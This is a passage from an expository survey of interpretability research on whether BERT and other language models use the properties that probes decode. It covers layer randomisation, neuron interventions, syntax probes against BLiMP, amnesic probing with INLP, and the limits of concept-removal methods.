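Conversely, a layer can matter even when a probe finds little in it. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, replaced some of BERT-base's layers with random weights, fine-tuned the whole model and measured how much accuracy it lost. The three tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They also trained linear probes for the same tasks on each layer of the frozen model.

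The probes performed near chance on the first six layers. Yet after fine-tuning, a model that kept those layers and had the later ones randomised did much better than one with every layer randomised. A layer can evidently help prepare for later computation without making the answer linearly decodable. The probe scores matched the importance of the layers more closely when fine-tuning used only 500 examples, perhaps because so little training leaves the model close to its frozen state.

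These probes were trained to predict the answer to each task rather than a linguistic property, so the study doesn't show whether BERT relies on any particular part of its grammatical knowledge. The study is relevant, though, to the claim that BERT's layers follow the stages of a traditional language-processing pipeline. When Tamkin and colleagues shuffled the layers before fine-tuning, average performance dropped almost to that of a randomly initialised network. BERT's layers therefore depend on their order, but this would be true whether or not the pipeline claim is correct.

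### Encoded against used neurons

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made the comparison inside a single vector. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, and by neuron they mean one of the 768 numbers in a word's representation. They ranked the neurons by their importance for properties such as tense, number and gender, using three methods:

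- The linear ranking puts first the neurons with the largest weights in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking repeatedly adds whichever neuron most improves a probe that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve.
- The mean-difference ranking, which they call Probeless, needs no probe. It puts first the neurons whose average values differ most between, say, singular and plural words.

They first trained probes on only the top neurons of each ranking. The Gaussian ranking gave the best accuracy for small sets of neurons. Accuracy also depended considerably on the probe, and in some cases a probe given a deliberately reversed ranking beat another probe given its own best ranking.

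To find out which neurons the model uses, they changed the neurons' values, ran the remaining layers as usual and looked at the word BERT predicted. Setting neurons to zero had surprisingly little effect, since in most cases they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 without more errors. They had more success moving each selected neuron i from its average for the current value z towards its average for another value z′:

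h_i ← h_i + α_i (q_i(z′) − q_i(z))

Here q_i(z) is the neuron's average over words with value z, and α_i is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. An intervention succeeded if BERT predicted the same word in a different form, such as *made* instead of *makes*. For Spanish gender at layer 2, moving 50 neurons from the mean-difference ranking succeeded for 37% of predictions, while setting the same number to zero never succeeded. The table shows the layer 12 success rate at the point where moving more neurons stopped increasing it, with the number of neurons in brackets.

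| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking gave the best small sets of neurons for probing but was the worst for changing the model's predictions in all three cases. The mean-difference ranking was usually behind the other two in probing but needed the fewest neurons to change predictions. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

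However, the mean-difference ranking has a built-in advantage in this test. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences. It therefore makes bigger changes with the same number of neurons, which may be why it also caused more errors unrelated to the property. The linear and Gaussian rankings aren't designed to select for this difference, and comparing them still shows that a ranking can be better for probing small sets of neurons and worse for changing the output. The words were also visible to BERT, so the experiment tested how it reproduces a word, not how it fills a gap.

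### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

If syntax probes measure something models rely on, models with better probe scores might also be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2 and Llama, seven were encoders like BERT, and four were versions of T5, which combines both designs. The encoders included RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but not BERT itself.

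Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 test suites covering 13 phenomena in English. Each suite has 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ minimally, such as *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* and the same sentence with *aggravates*. A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For encoders, they used a substitute for this probability, computed from the model's predictions for the individual words.

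They trained three syntax probes on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant of it that rotates the vector space and then stretches or shrinks each dimension, and a head-word probe, which predicts the word each word depends on and so also has to get the direction of the link right. They selected the best layer for each model and applied the probes to BLiMP's acceptable sentences.

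Some models may simply have better vectors, which could raise both probe scores and BLiMP accuracy without any direct connection between the two. The researchers therefore added a control probe that predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe's vector space, using only pairs with the same part of speech. They then fitted two regressions across the 32 models:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + ε

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

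where y is BLiMP accuracy, x₁ is the syntax probe's score, x₂ is the control probe's score and ε is the part the regression leaves unexplained. The table gives the adjusted R² when each probe is the only predictor. This is roughly the share of the variation between models that the probe explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the probe explains nothing. The p-values are in brackets, and those for single phenomena include a correction for testing 13 of them.

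| BLiMP accuracy on | Structural probe | Rotated variant | Head-word probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suites | 0.049 (0.117) | 0.035 (0.157) | −0.033 (0.998) | 0.032 (0.165) |
| Anaphor agreement (*herself*, *themselves*) | 0.268 (0.019) | 0.364 (0.002) | 0.005 (1.0) | 0.005 (1.0) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.007 (1.0) | 0.014 (1.0) | 0.041 (1.0) | 0.151 (0.178) |
| Filler-gap dependencies (*what* and the verb it belongs to) | −0.033 (1.0) | −0.027 (1.0) | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.016 (1.0) |
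| Irregular forms | −0.029 (1.0) | −0.016 (1.0) | −0.026 (1.0) | 0.299 (0.009) |

No syntax probe significantly predicted overall accuracy. The failure on subject-verb agreement is the most surprising, because Hewitt and Manning had suggested that the geometry their probe found could explain agreement. Syntax probes gave significant results only for anaphor agreement. Agarwal and colleagues thought these were probably spurious, since even the control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms.

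That argument is reasonable but not decisive. The control probe didn't predict anaphor agreement at all, and the structural probe's result remained significant when they added the control to the regression (p = 0.040). The overall result is also less clearly negative than their claim that probing "does not at all predict" performance on such tests. The structural probe's correlation with overall accuracy works out at about 0.28, below the roughly 0.35 needed for significance with 32 models, so the study is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a modest one.

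The choice of models may have added noise. Three of the encoders are versions of ELECTRA trained to detect replaced words instead of predicting missing ones, so it's unclear how well the substitute for sentence probability suits them.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. In the *prints* example, the crucial link should be the one between *prints* and *aggravate*, because it identifies the subject. For four difficult suites, they checked whether the structural probe found the crucial link in the same sentences that the model judged correctly. In three of the four, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If the probe and the model were each right about half the time, unrelated results would also match about half the time.

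Finally, for each model and suite, they compared the average UUAS of sentences from correctly and incorrectly judged pairs. In 26 of the 67 suites, at least one model had significantly higher UUAS for the pairs it judged correctly. This held for at least five models in only 8 suites, so the link between UUAS and correct judgments looks weaker when more models are required to show it. A test can also easily miss a difference when a model makes few mistakes, since a model with 98% accuracy on a suite leaves only 20 sentences in the incorrect group.

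These findings show that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar directly. They are weaker evidence about whether models use the syntax they encode, because the study changed nothing inside the models. Every model might use its encoding of syntax but differ from the others in something else that BLiMP requires, such as knowledge of individual words.

### Readable before causal

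Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did change the vectors, and at different stages of training. The preprint covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published intermediate versions, at eight points from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks were narrow choices between fixed answers. Xun trained a probe to predict a target variable from the model's vectors, then added the probe's direction to the vectors and measured the change e in the score of the correct answer. Random directions of the same length provided the comparison:

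z = (e − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of those effects

From step 1,000 onward, the probe ranked a positive example above a negative one at least 99% of the time at every model size. The 12-billion-parameter model's own answers did so only 52.4% of the time at step 1,000, barely better than chance, and 90.9% of the time by the end of training. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect (z between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it had the opposite of the intended effect. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

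In the experiment, a direction good for reading a variable was almost always useless for changing the answer. This result is uncertain for the two largest models, because the largest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016, below the noise level of about 0.03 that Xun reports for those sizes. The subtitle states that representations become readable "before they become causal", but the experiment never showed them becoming causal in any lasting way.

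The result also doesn't show that the models ignore the variable. A probe's direction best separates the probe's training examples, but the model may use the same information along a different direction or at several positions at once. Xun tested only one direction at one place in each network. A repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but it counted as only weak support under the study's own rules. The preprint is a useful warning against assuming that a probe's direction can control a model, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads.

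### When extractability predicts use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that how easily a probe can extract a property does help to predict whether a model will rely on it. They wanted to explain why probes find rich linguistic structure in pretrained models, yet fine-tuned models often fail on test sentences designed to check whether they use that structure.

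Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to reject sentences with agreement errors, and most of the incorrect training sentences happen to contain the word *often*. BERT could learn the agreement rule or just look for *often*. Lovering and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on two things. One is the evidence in the training data, meaning how frequently the shortcut and the intended property come apart. The other is how easily each can be extracted before fine-tuning, which they measured by description length (a shorter code means easier extraction):

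relative extractability = description length of the shortcut / description length of the intended property

If the shortcut takes 100 kilobits and agreement takes 400, the ratio is 0.25, and the model should need many sentences in which relying on *often* gives the wrong answer before it adopts the agreement rule. It should need few if both take 100 kilobits. This pattern held in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference when models learn from rewards instead of labelled answers.

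Miaschi and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, probed BERT for a wide range of sentence properties and fine-tuned it to identify a writer's native language. BERT was more likely to classify a sentence correctly when the sentence's linguistic properties were easier to decode from the vectors. But fine-tuning also tended to make such properties harder to decode, which suggests that the task may not rely on all of them. A third factor could explain the correlation. For example, unusual sentences may be harder both to probe and to classify.

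These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Ravichander and colleagues made a property useless for the task and found that a probe could still decode it, so decodability isn't sufficient for use. When Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a task where two properties were both useful, the model was more likely to use the more extractable one. This doesn't imply that a model uses every property a probe can extract, or that a model with higher probe scores than another will be better at grammar.

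*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) supports this reading with experiments on RoBERTa that treat extracting a feature and preferring to use it as separate things a model must learn. The study first checked that a model could learn a linguistic feature when the training data left no alternative. It then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous data that fitted a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well, to see which rule the model generalised. Models learned to prefer linguistic rules through pretraining, but only with abundant data. A model can therefore represent a linguistic feature well enough to learn from it and still prefer a surface feature.

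It is still unclear whether extractability causes a model to prefer a property. Importance during pretraining might make a property both easy to extract and likely to be used, without either causing the other. Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish a causal relationship, and suggest using additional training to change how extractable a property is before fine-tuning. If making agreement easier to extract led BERT to adopt the agreement rule with fewer counterexamples to the shortcut, across the same fine-tuning datasets, that would support a causal role for extractability. Researchers would still have to change the encoding of agreement in the fine-tuned model to find out whether its answers depend on that encoding.

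## Amnesic probing: removing a property and watching BERT's predictions

Amnesic probing tests whether BERT uses a property by removing that property from its vectors and checking how its predictions change. Elazar and colleagues introduced the method in a paper they posted in 2020 and published in 2021. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, for example, removing part of speech should make its predictions worse. If the predictions barely change, part of speech probably contributed little.

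Almost any damage to BERT's vectors can hurt its predictions, so a drop in accuracy is evidence of use only if the removal took out little besides the intended property. If accuracy does not change, BERT could still be relying on whatever part of the property was left, so the removal must have been complete for the result to count as evidence against use.

Amnesic probing starts with an ordinary probe. Elazar and colleagues reason that a model cannot use information that no probe can extract, so there is no point in removing it. This assumption is reasonable at the last layer, which feeds into a linear output layer, but less safe at early layers. Tamkin and colleagues found that layers can matter in fine-tuning even when linear probes on them perform near chance.

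### How INLP removes a property

Elazar and colleagues wanted to study BERT as it is, so they removed the property with Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). Training the network against a classifier that detects the property, as Ravichander and colleagues did, would have changed BERT itself. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had developed INLP in *Null It Out*, mainly to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender and race.

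A linear probe computes its scores as Wh + b, so it responds to the vector h only through the product Wh. The null space of W is the set of vectors for which this product is zero:

N(W) = {h : Wh = 0}

INLP moves every vector to the nearest point in this space by multiplying it by the projection matrix

P_N(W) = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

Here I is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that works even when some rows of W are combinations of others. If the probe has only one row, w, the projection simplifies to

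Ph = h − (w · h / w · w) w

The fraction measures how far h extends in the direction of w, and the formula subtracts that part.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with a noun at (2, 1) and a verb at (−1, −2). A probe has learned w = (3, 4) and labels positive scores as nouns. The noun scores 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 and the verb scores −11. Since w · w = 25, the projection gives

noun: (2, 1) − (10/25)(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6)

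verb: (−1, −2) + (11/25)(3, 4) = (0.32, −0.24)

Both points now score 0, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. But they are still different points, and a second probe with w = (4, −3) would give the noun 5 and the verb 2. A cut-off between these values would label both correctly. If other nouns and verbs differ in the same way, INLP has to project again. In two dimensions, a second projection moves every vector to (0, 0), which also destroys everything else the vectors encoded.

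INLP repeats these steps in the full 768 dimensions. It trains a probe W₀ and projects the vectors, then trains a new probe W₁ on the projected vectors and projects again. The complete removal is the product

P = P_N(W_m) … P_N(W₁) P_N(W₀)

Each new probe finds directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the product of the projections is also a projection, onto the vectors h for which every probe gives Wh = 0. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the newest probe came within one percentage point of the majority baseline on development data. For coarse parts of speech, this took 22 rounds, each removing up to 12 directions, one for each label.

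Repetition matters because a property can be encoded in many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe vectors of words associated with men or women. After they removed ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as *he* and *she*, a linear classifier could still separate the two groups with 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP reduced its accuracy to 54.4%.

### The random-direction and gold-label controls

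BERT's predictions may get worse simply because INLP has removed many directions. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If random removal does less damage than INLP, they conclude that INLP removed directions that matter for word prediction. Otherwise, they conclude that there is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

INLP may also remove information that only correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence, which is somewhat predictive of its syntactic function. The gold-label control is meant to detect this. The researchers gave each label its own vector of 32 numbers, appended the correct label's vector to the damaged representation, and retrained the output layer with the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. If it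 doesn't, INLP must have removed something else too.

Passing this second control is weaker evidence than failing it, because the retrained output layer can learn to use remaining information that the original layer did not use. A full recovery therefore doesn't prove that the removal was precise. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP may have removed unrelated properties whose loss the retrained model then compensates for.

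Elazar and colleagues also considered using Hewitt and Liang's control task, but argued that it doesn't suit amnesic probing. A probe solves that task by recognising words, so applying INLP to it removes word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. They ran the test anyway and report in an appendix that removing the control task's directions damaged BERT's predictions more than removing random ones, but less than removing the linguistic properties.

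### Results with visible words

The table gives the results for BERT-base's last layer when the word is visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly 94.12% of the time in the data for the first three properties and 94.00% in the data for the last three. The last three columns give its accuracy after INLP, after random removal, and after INLP with the correct labels restored. All values except the number of directions are percentages.

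| Property | Directions removed | Majority baseline | Probe | After INLP | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.44 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.22 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.76 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.09 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
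| Phrase start | 36 | 59.25 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 58.51 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Phrase starts are easy to decode, with a probe accuracy of 85.12%, 26 points above the majority baseline. Yet removing them did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which was 94.00% before and 94.21% after. Coarse parts of speech had a probe accuracy of 92.34%, and removing them lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. The two probe scores alone give no reason to expect such different outcomes.

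Elazar and colleagues also compared BERT's whole probability distribution before and after removal, since the top prediction can stay the same while the other probabilities change. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D_KL = Σ_w P(w) log( P(w) / P′(w) )

where P and P′ are the two distributions over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical. For coarse parts of speech, it was 3.21 after INLP and 0.36 after random removal. For phrase starts, it was 0.01 in both cases, so the removal changed almost nothing in BERT's output.

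Removing information about phrase starts and ends raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 0.21 and 0.32 points. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the information slightly harms prediction at the last layer. For gains this small, reported without a margin of error, "no effect" is a safer reading. The researchers suggested that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them at the last one.

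The gold-label results need their own baseline because adding labels and retraining raises accuracy even when nothing is missing, by 3 to 4 points according to Elazar and colleagues. Full recovery should therefore give about 97% or 98%, not 94%. Coarse parts of speech met this standard at 97.26%, and named entities came close at 96.06%. Fine parts of speech fell short at 92.68%. Accuracy for dependency labels was only 73.78%, so INLP must have destroyed much more than the labels.

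For dependency labels, INLP nominally removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Random removal on the same scale lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, a drop 94% as large as INLP's. By the researchers' rule, the remaining gap of about five points still counts as evidence of use, but it compares two versions of BERT that have both lost most of their accuracy. The two removals may also differ in size, because some of INLP's directions overlap. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports a re-run in which 779 such directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 629, and random removal did more damage than INLP for both dependency labels and fine parts of speech.

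In the unmasked results, the evidence that BERT uses a property is therefore most convincing for coarse parts of speech and named entities. For both, INLP left most of the representation space intact, removing random directions lowered accuracy only about a seventh as much as INLP did, and restoring the labels brought back nearly all of the lost accuracy.

### Results with masked words

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word masked, as it usually is when BERT predicts a word in pretraining. They trained new probes and removed each property from the vector at the mask token.

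| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Before removal | After INLP | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.19 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 78.32 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84.40 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Named entity | 95 | 90.68 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
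| Phrase start | 35 | 85.53 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.21 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

For dependency labels, INLP and random removal both gave 4.67% and a divergence of 7.77. By the researchers' rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels to fill in hidden words.

The two accuracies are probably equal because both removals erased all the information in the vectors. A space of 768 dimensions cannot hold 820 independent directions, so removing 820 random ones moves every vector to zero. The output layer then makes the same prediction at every position, and 4.67% is presumably how often that single word is correct. Elazar and colleagues note that removing dependency labels also took out all the information in this case. The 20.46% with gold labels would then be roughly what an output layer can achieve from the dependency label alone.

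Removing coarse parts of speech with INLP again had a clear effect, lowering accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for random removal. The gold labels are harder to interpret here than with visible words. BERT couldn't identify the hidden word's part of speech with certainty, so supplying the correct coarse label adds information and raises accuracy to 66.49%, above the original 56.98%. Fine labels are more specific and should help at least as much, but accuracy with them reaches only 59.51%. This suggests that removing fine parts of speech also destroyed other useful information, even though accuracy is still above its original level.

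For hidden words, using INLP to remove information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.82 points for phrase starts and 1.52 for phrase ends, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for random removal. These differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if BERT used phrase boundaries. The finding that BERT encodes phrase boundaries without using them is therefore clearer for visible words than for hidden ones.

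### Probe accuracy and importance

The paper's abstract states that probing performance "is not correlated to task importance". This claim is based on a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, reported as 8.5 with p = 0.871. A Spearman correlation cannot exceed 1, so the 8.5 is presumably a percentage. Recalculating from the unmasked results above gives a correlation of 0.086 between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal, which fits both printed values.

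This correlation is based on six properties. With six points, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would probably miss even a fairly strong relationship.

The result also depends on using raw probe accuracy. The named-entity probe ranks first of the six on accuracy but last on its lead over the majority baseline. The paper does not report the following correlations, which are calculated from its published figures. The drop is word accuracy before INLP minus word accuracy after it.

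| Ranking of the properties | Correlation with the drop in word accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | −0.09 |
| Probe accuracy minus majority baseline | 0.77 |
| Share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids | 0.60 |
| Number of directions removed | 1.00 |

The first value is negative because removing a more important property leaves accuracy lower. The correlation becomes fairly strong when the ranking accounts for the majority baseline, although neither 0.77 nor 0.60 is significant with six points.

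The number of removed directions, in the last row, puts the six properties in exactly the same order as the drop in accuracy, from dependency labels down to phrase ends. INLP removes more directions in each round for a property with many labels, and removing more directions does more damage of every kind. The drop therefore partly measures the size of the operation, and neither the absence of a correlation nor the 0.77 is much evidence of how decodability relates to importance. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the amounts removed differ, but the same objection applies to their correlation.

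Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. One clear counterexample is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that BERT uses a property, and phrase starts, tested at the last layer with the words visible, are a good candidate.

### Which words lose the most

An average drop doesn't show what went wrong with the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues broke down the masked results for coarse parts of speech by the type of the hidden word. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, for nine of the twelve types.

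| Hidden word | Before removal | After INLP | Drop from INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.4 | 18.7 | 77.7 | 95.7 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 4.3 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 16.6 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 33.2 | 37.1 | 61.9 |
| Adposition | 73.8 | 37.9 | 35.9 | 72.2 |
| Punctuation | 80.7 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 81.0 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 35.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 34.3 | 8.6 | 38.9 |
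| Numeral | 40.3 | 33.4 | 6.9 | 40.2 |

BERT's predictions worsened most for determiners, conjunctions and particles. These are small, closed classes, so knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, and *the* is often correct, whereas knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands. If BERT uses part of speech to narrow down the candidates, removing that information should worsen its predictions most for the closed classes.

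The wrong answers also changed as this explanation predicts. In the sentences the researchers inspected, *and* became *rotate*, *of* became *say*, and *a* became *final*. For a more systematic count, they used an automatic tagger. At 12,700 positions where the correct answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

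This is better evidence that BERT uses part of speech than the overall drop is, because general damage wouldn't obviously turn function words into nouns and verbs. Removing the same number of random directions left determiners and particles almost unaffected. But function words are also by far the most frequent words in English, so INLP may have removed something closer to word frequency than to part of speech, and the breakdown doesn't show which.

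In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed only the distinction between one part of speech and all the others. They used 60 rounds of INLP each time, which also avoids comparing removals of different sizes. Overall accuracy was 56.98% before any removal and between 56.05% and 56.49% after random removal. It fell to 51.04% when they removed the distinction between determiners and other words, and to 53.12% when they removed the one for punctuation. Removing the distinction for nouns reduced it to 55.79%, and for adjectives to 55.95%, both only slightly lower than after random removal. Some of these differences reflect how common each type of word is, since a rare type can affect only a few predictions.

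### Removal at earlier layers

The results so far concern the last layer. Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let the rest of BERT run as usual, so they could compare the results with the claim that BERT's layers form a pipeline. They trained a separate projection for each layer and left special tokens such as the separator unchanged.

The researchers first trained new probes on later layers to check whether those layers restore what INLP removes. When the words were visible and the researchers removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers largely restored the information, and the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. After removal from the higher layers, scores were 17 to 46 points lower. BERT probably recovers from early removal because the word is still identifiable, so it can work out the part of speech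 again.

With masked words, the pattern reversed, and BERT recovered less of the property after removal from the lower layers. After INLP removed part of speech from layer 2, probes on all later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, against a majority baseline of 31.76%. A mask token doesn't identify the word, so BERT has to infer the part of speech from context, and the removal apparently disrupted this process early.

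The researchers then measured how much removal at each layer affected the final word prediction, compared with random removal at the same layer. The table lists the layers where the effect was greatest.

| Property | Visible words | Masked words |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 11 | around 3, and 12 |
| Named entity | 11 | 4 |
| Phrase start | – | 5 and 7 |
| Phrase end | – | 6 |

Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe a pipeline in which parts of speech come first and entities come later. The entity result for visible words agrees with this, since removing entity information at layer 11 caused a drop of 31.09 points. But removing parts of speech also had its largest effect at layer 11, a drop of 40.99 points. A probe could decode parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, so decodability alone would have given little reason to single out layer 11. *LEACE (2023)* also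 reports the largest effect for visible words at layer 11 with its new removal method of the same name, but at layer 6 in its own run with INLP.

Masking the word moved the most important layer for entities from 11 to 4 and gave parts of speech an early peak at about layer 3. Whether or not the word was masked, the two properties were at most about one layer apart, ignoring the second peak at layer 12. So the layer at which a property matters seems to depend more on what BERT has to predict than on a fixed order of linguistic stages. The original pipeline study mainly used BERT-large, so the layer numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in order remains.

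A large effect at layer 11 also doesn't necessarily mean that BERT works out part of speech there. The effect may be large because only one later layer can compensate for the removal. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because removal at layer 12, which has no later layers, lowered accuracy by only 27.7 points more than random removal did. For every property, removal at some layers improved the prediction of visible words.

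The experiments don't show whether later stages depend on earlier ones, as the pipeline claim requires. To test that, a researcher could remove part-of-speech information at a low layer and check whether entities or semantic roles become harder to decode at a higher one. Elazar and colleagues tested only whether each removed property could be decoded again and how well BERT predicted words.

### Linear removal and correlated features

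INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to the gender-associated GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still identified the gender 85.0% of the time. Another non-linear classifier performed at chance, so what remains detectable depends on the type of classifier.

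This limitation matters less at BERT's last layer, because the output layer computes its word scores linearly. The layers that follow an earlier layer are non-linear and may use information that INLP has left behind, so a small effect at an earlier layer is weak evidence that BERT doesn't need the property. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property sometimes even raised probe accuracy in later layers.

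They also warn that the probes inside INLP can rely on any feature that correlates with the correct labels, and that INLP then removes that feature whether or not it belongs to the property. BERT may not even have a separate representation of part of speech that any method could remove without affecting anything else. They therefore describe the removed information as only an approximation of the property and advise caution about causal interpretations. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude without this qualification that dependency information, parts of speech and named entities "are important for word prediction". Their experiments support this well for coarse parts of speech, less well for named entities, and hardly at all for dependency labels.

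## Whether the removal takes out only the intended property

Amnesic probing overestimates how much BERT depends on a property if the removal also takes out other information, and underestimates it if the removal leaves some of the property behind.

Removal can take out more than the intended property. For example, removing syntactic function may also erase information about word position, because English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it.

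INLP did not fully remove gender from GloVe vectors, since a small neural network could still identify it 85.0% of the time afterward. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment with their own method, mean projection, and the network's accuracy was still 81.6%. Linear classifiers performed close to chance after either method.

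### Why a probe also uses correlated features

Researchers already knew that a probe will use features correlated with the intended property if they raise its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe may use these features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

The proof assumes conditions that should make it easy for a probe to find only the property. The model's vector z is fixed and has two separate parts, z_p for the property and z_m for the main task, and z_p alone is enough to label every training example correctly. The proof also assumes that the property correlates with the main task, at least in the hardest cases. Among the examples closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only z_p, z_m would separate the labels too.

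INLP's probes are linear support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Under these assumptions, such a probe always gives some weight to the task part:

c(z) = w_p · z_p + w_m · z_m, with w_m ≠ 0

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with profession as the main task and gender as the property. Suppose the first number in a vector is positive for teachers and negative for builders, and the second is positive for women and negative for men.

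| Person | Original vector | After one INLP projection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, teacher | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Woman, builder | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Man, builder | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, builder | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Man, teacher | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A gender probe that uses only the second number labels everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe with w = (1, 1) also labels everyone correctly, but its margin is 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out (1, 1) then gives the vectors in the last column.

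A profession classifier that reads only the sign of the first number was right about all six people before the projection. Now it is right about two, wrong about two, and unable to classify the other two. Its answers now depend on gender, because the projection made the first number negative or zero for women and positive or zero for men. The classifier did not use gender before the projection, but the drop in accuracy would suggest that it did.

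Kumar and colleagues also proved that later INLP projections cannot repair this damage. Each further projection along a new direction shortens the vectors, and after enough rounds they contain no information about either the property or the main task.

### Experiments on classifiers that don't use the property

To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that they knew did not use a given property, so they trained each one on data in which that property never varied, as Ravichander and colleagues had done with their control datasets. One classifier, based on RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as *nobody*. Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words, and the property was sentence length.

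The researchers then applied INLP, using data in which the property did correlate with the main task. They measured the correlation by κ, the share of examples in which the two labels match, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. If INLP had removed only that property, the classifiers' accuracy should not have changed. But on the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance for every value of κ except 0.5, and on the tweets it fell below 60%. On the artificial task, it always fell to chance eventually, and sooner when the correlation was stronger.

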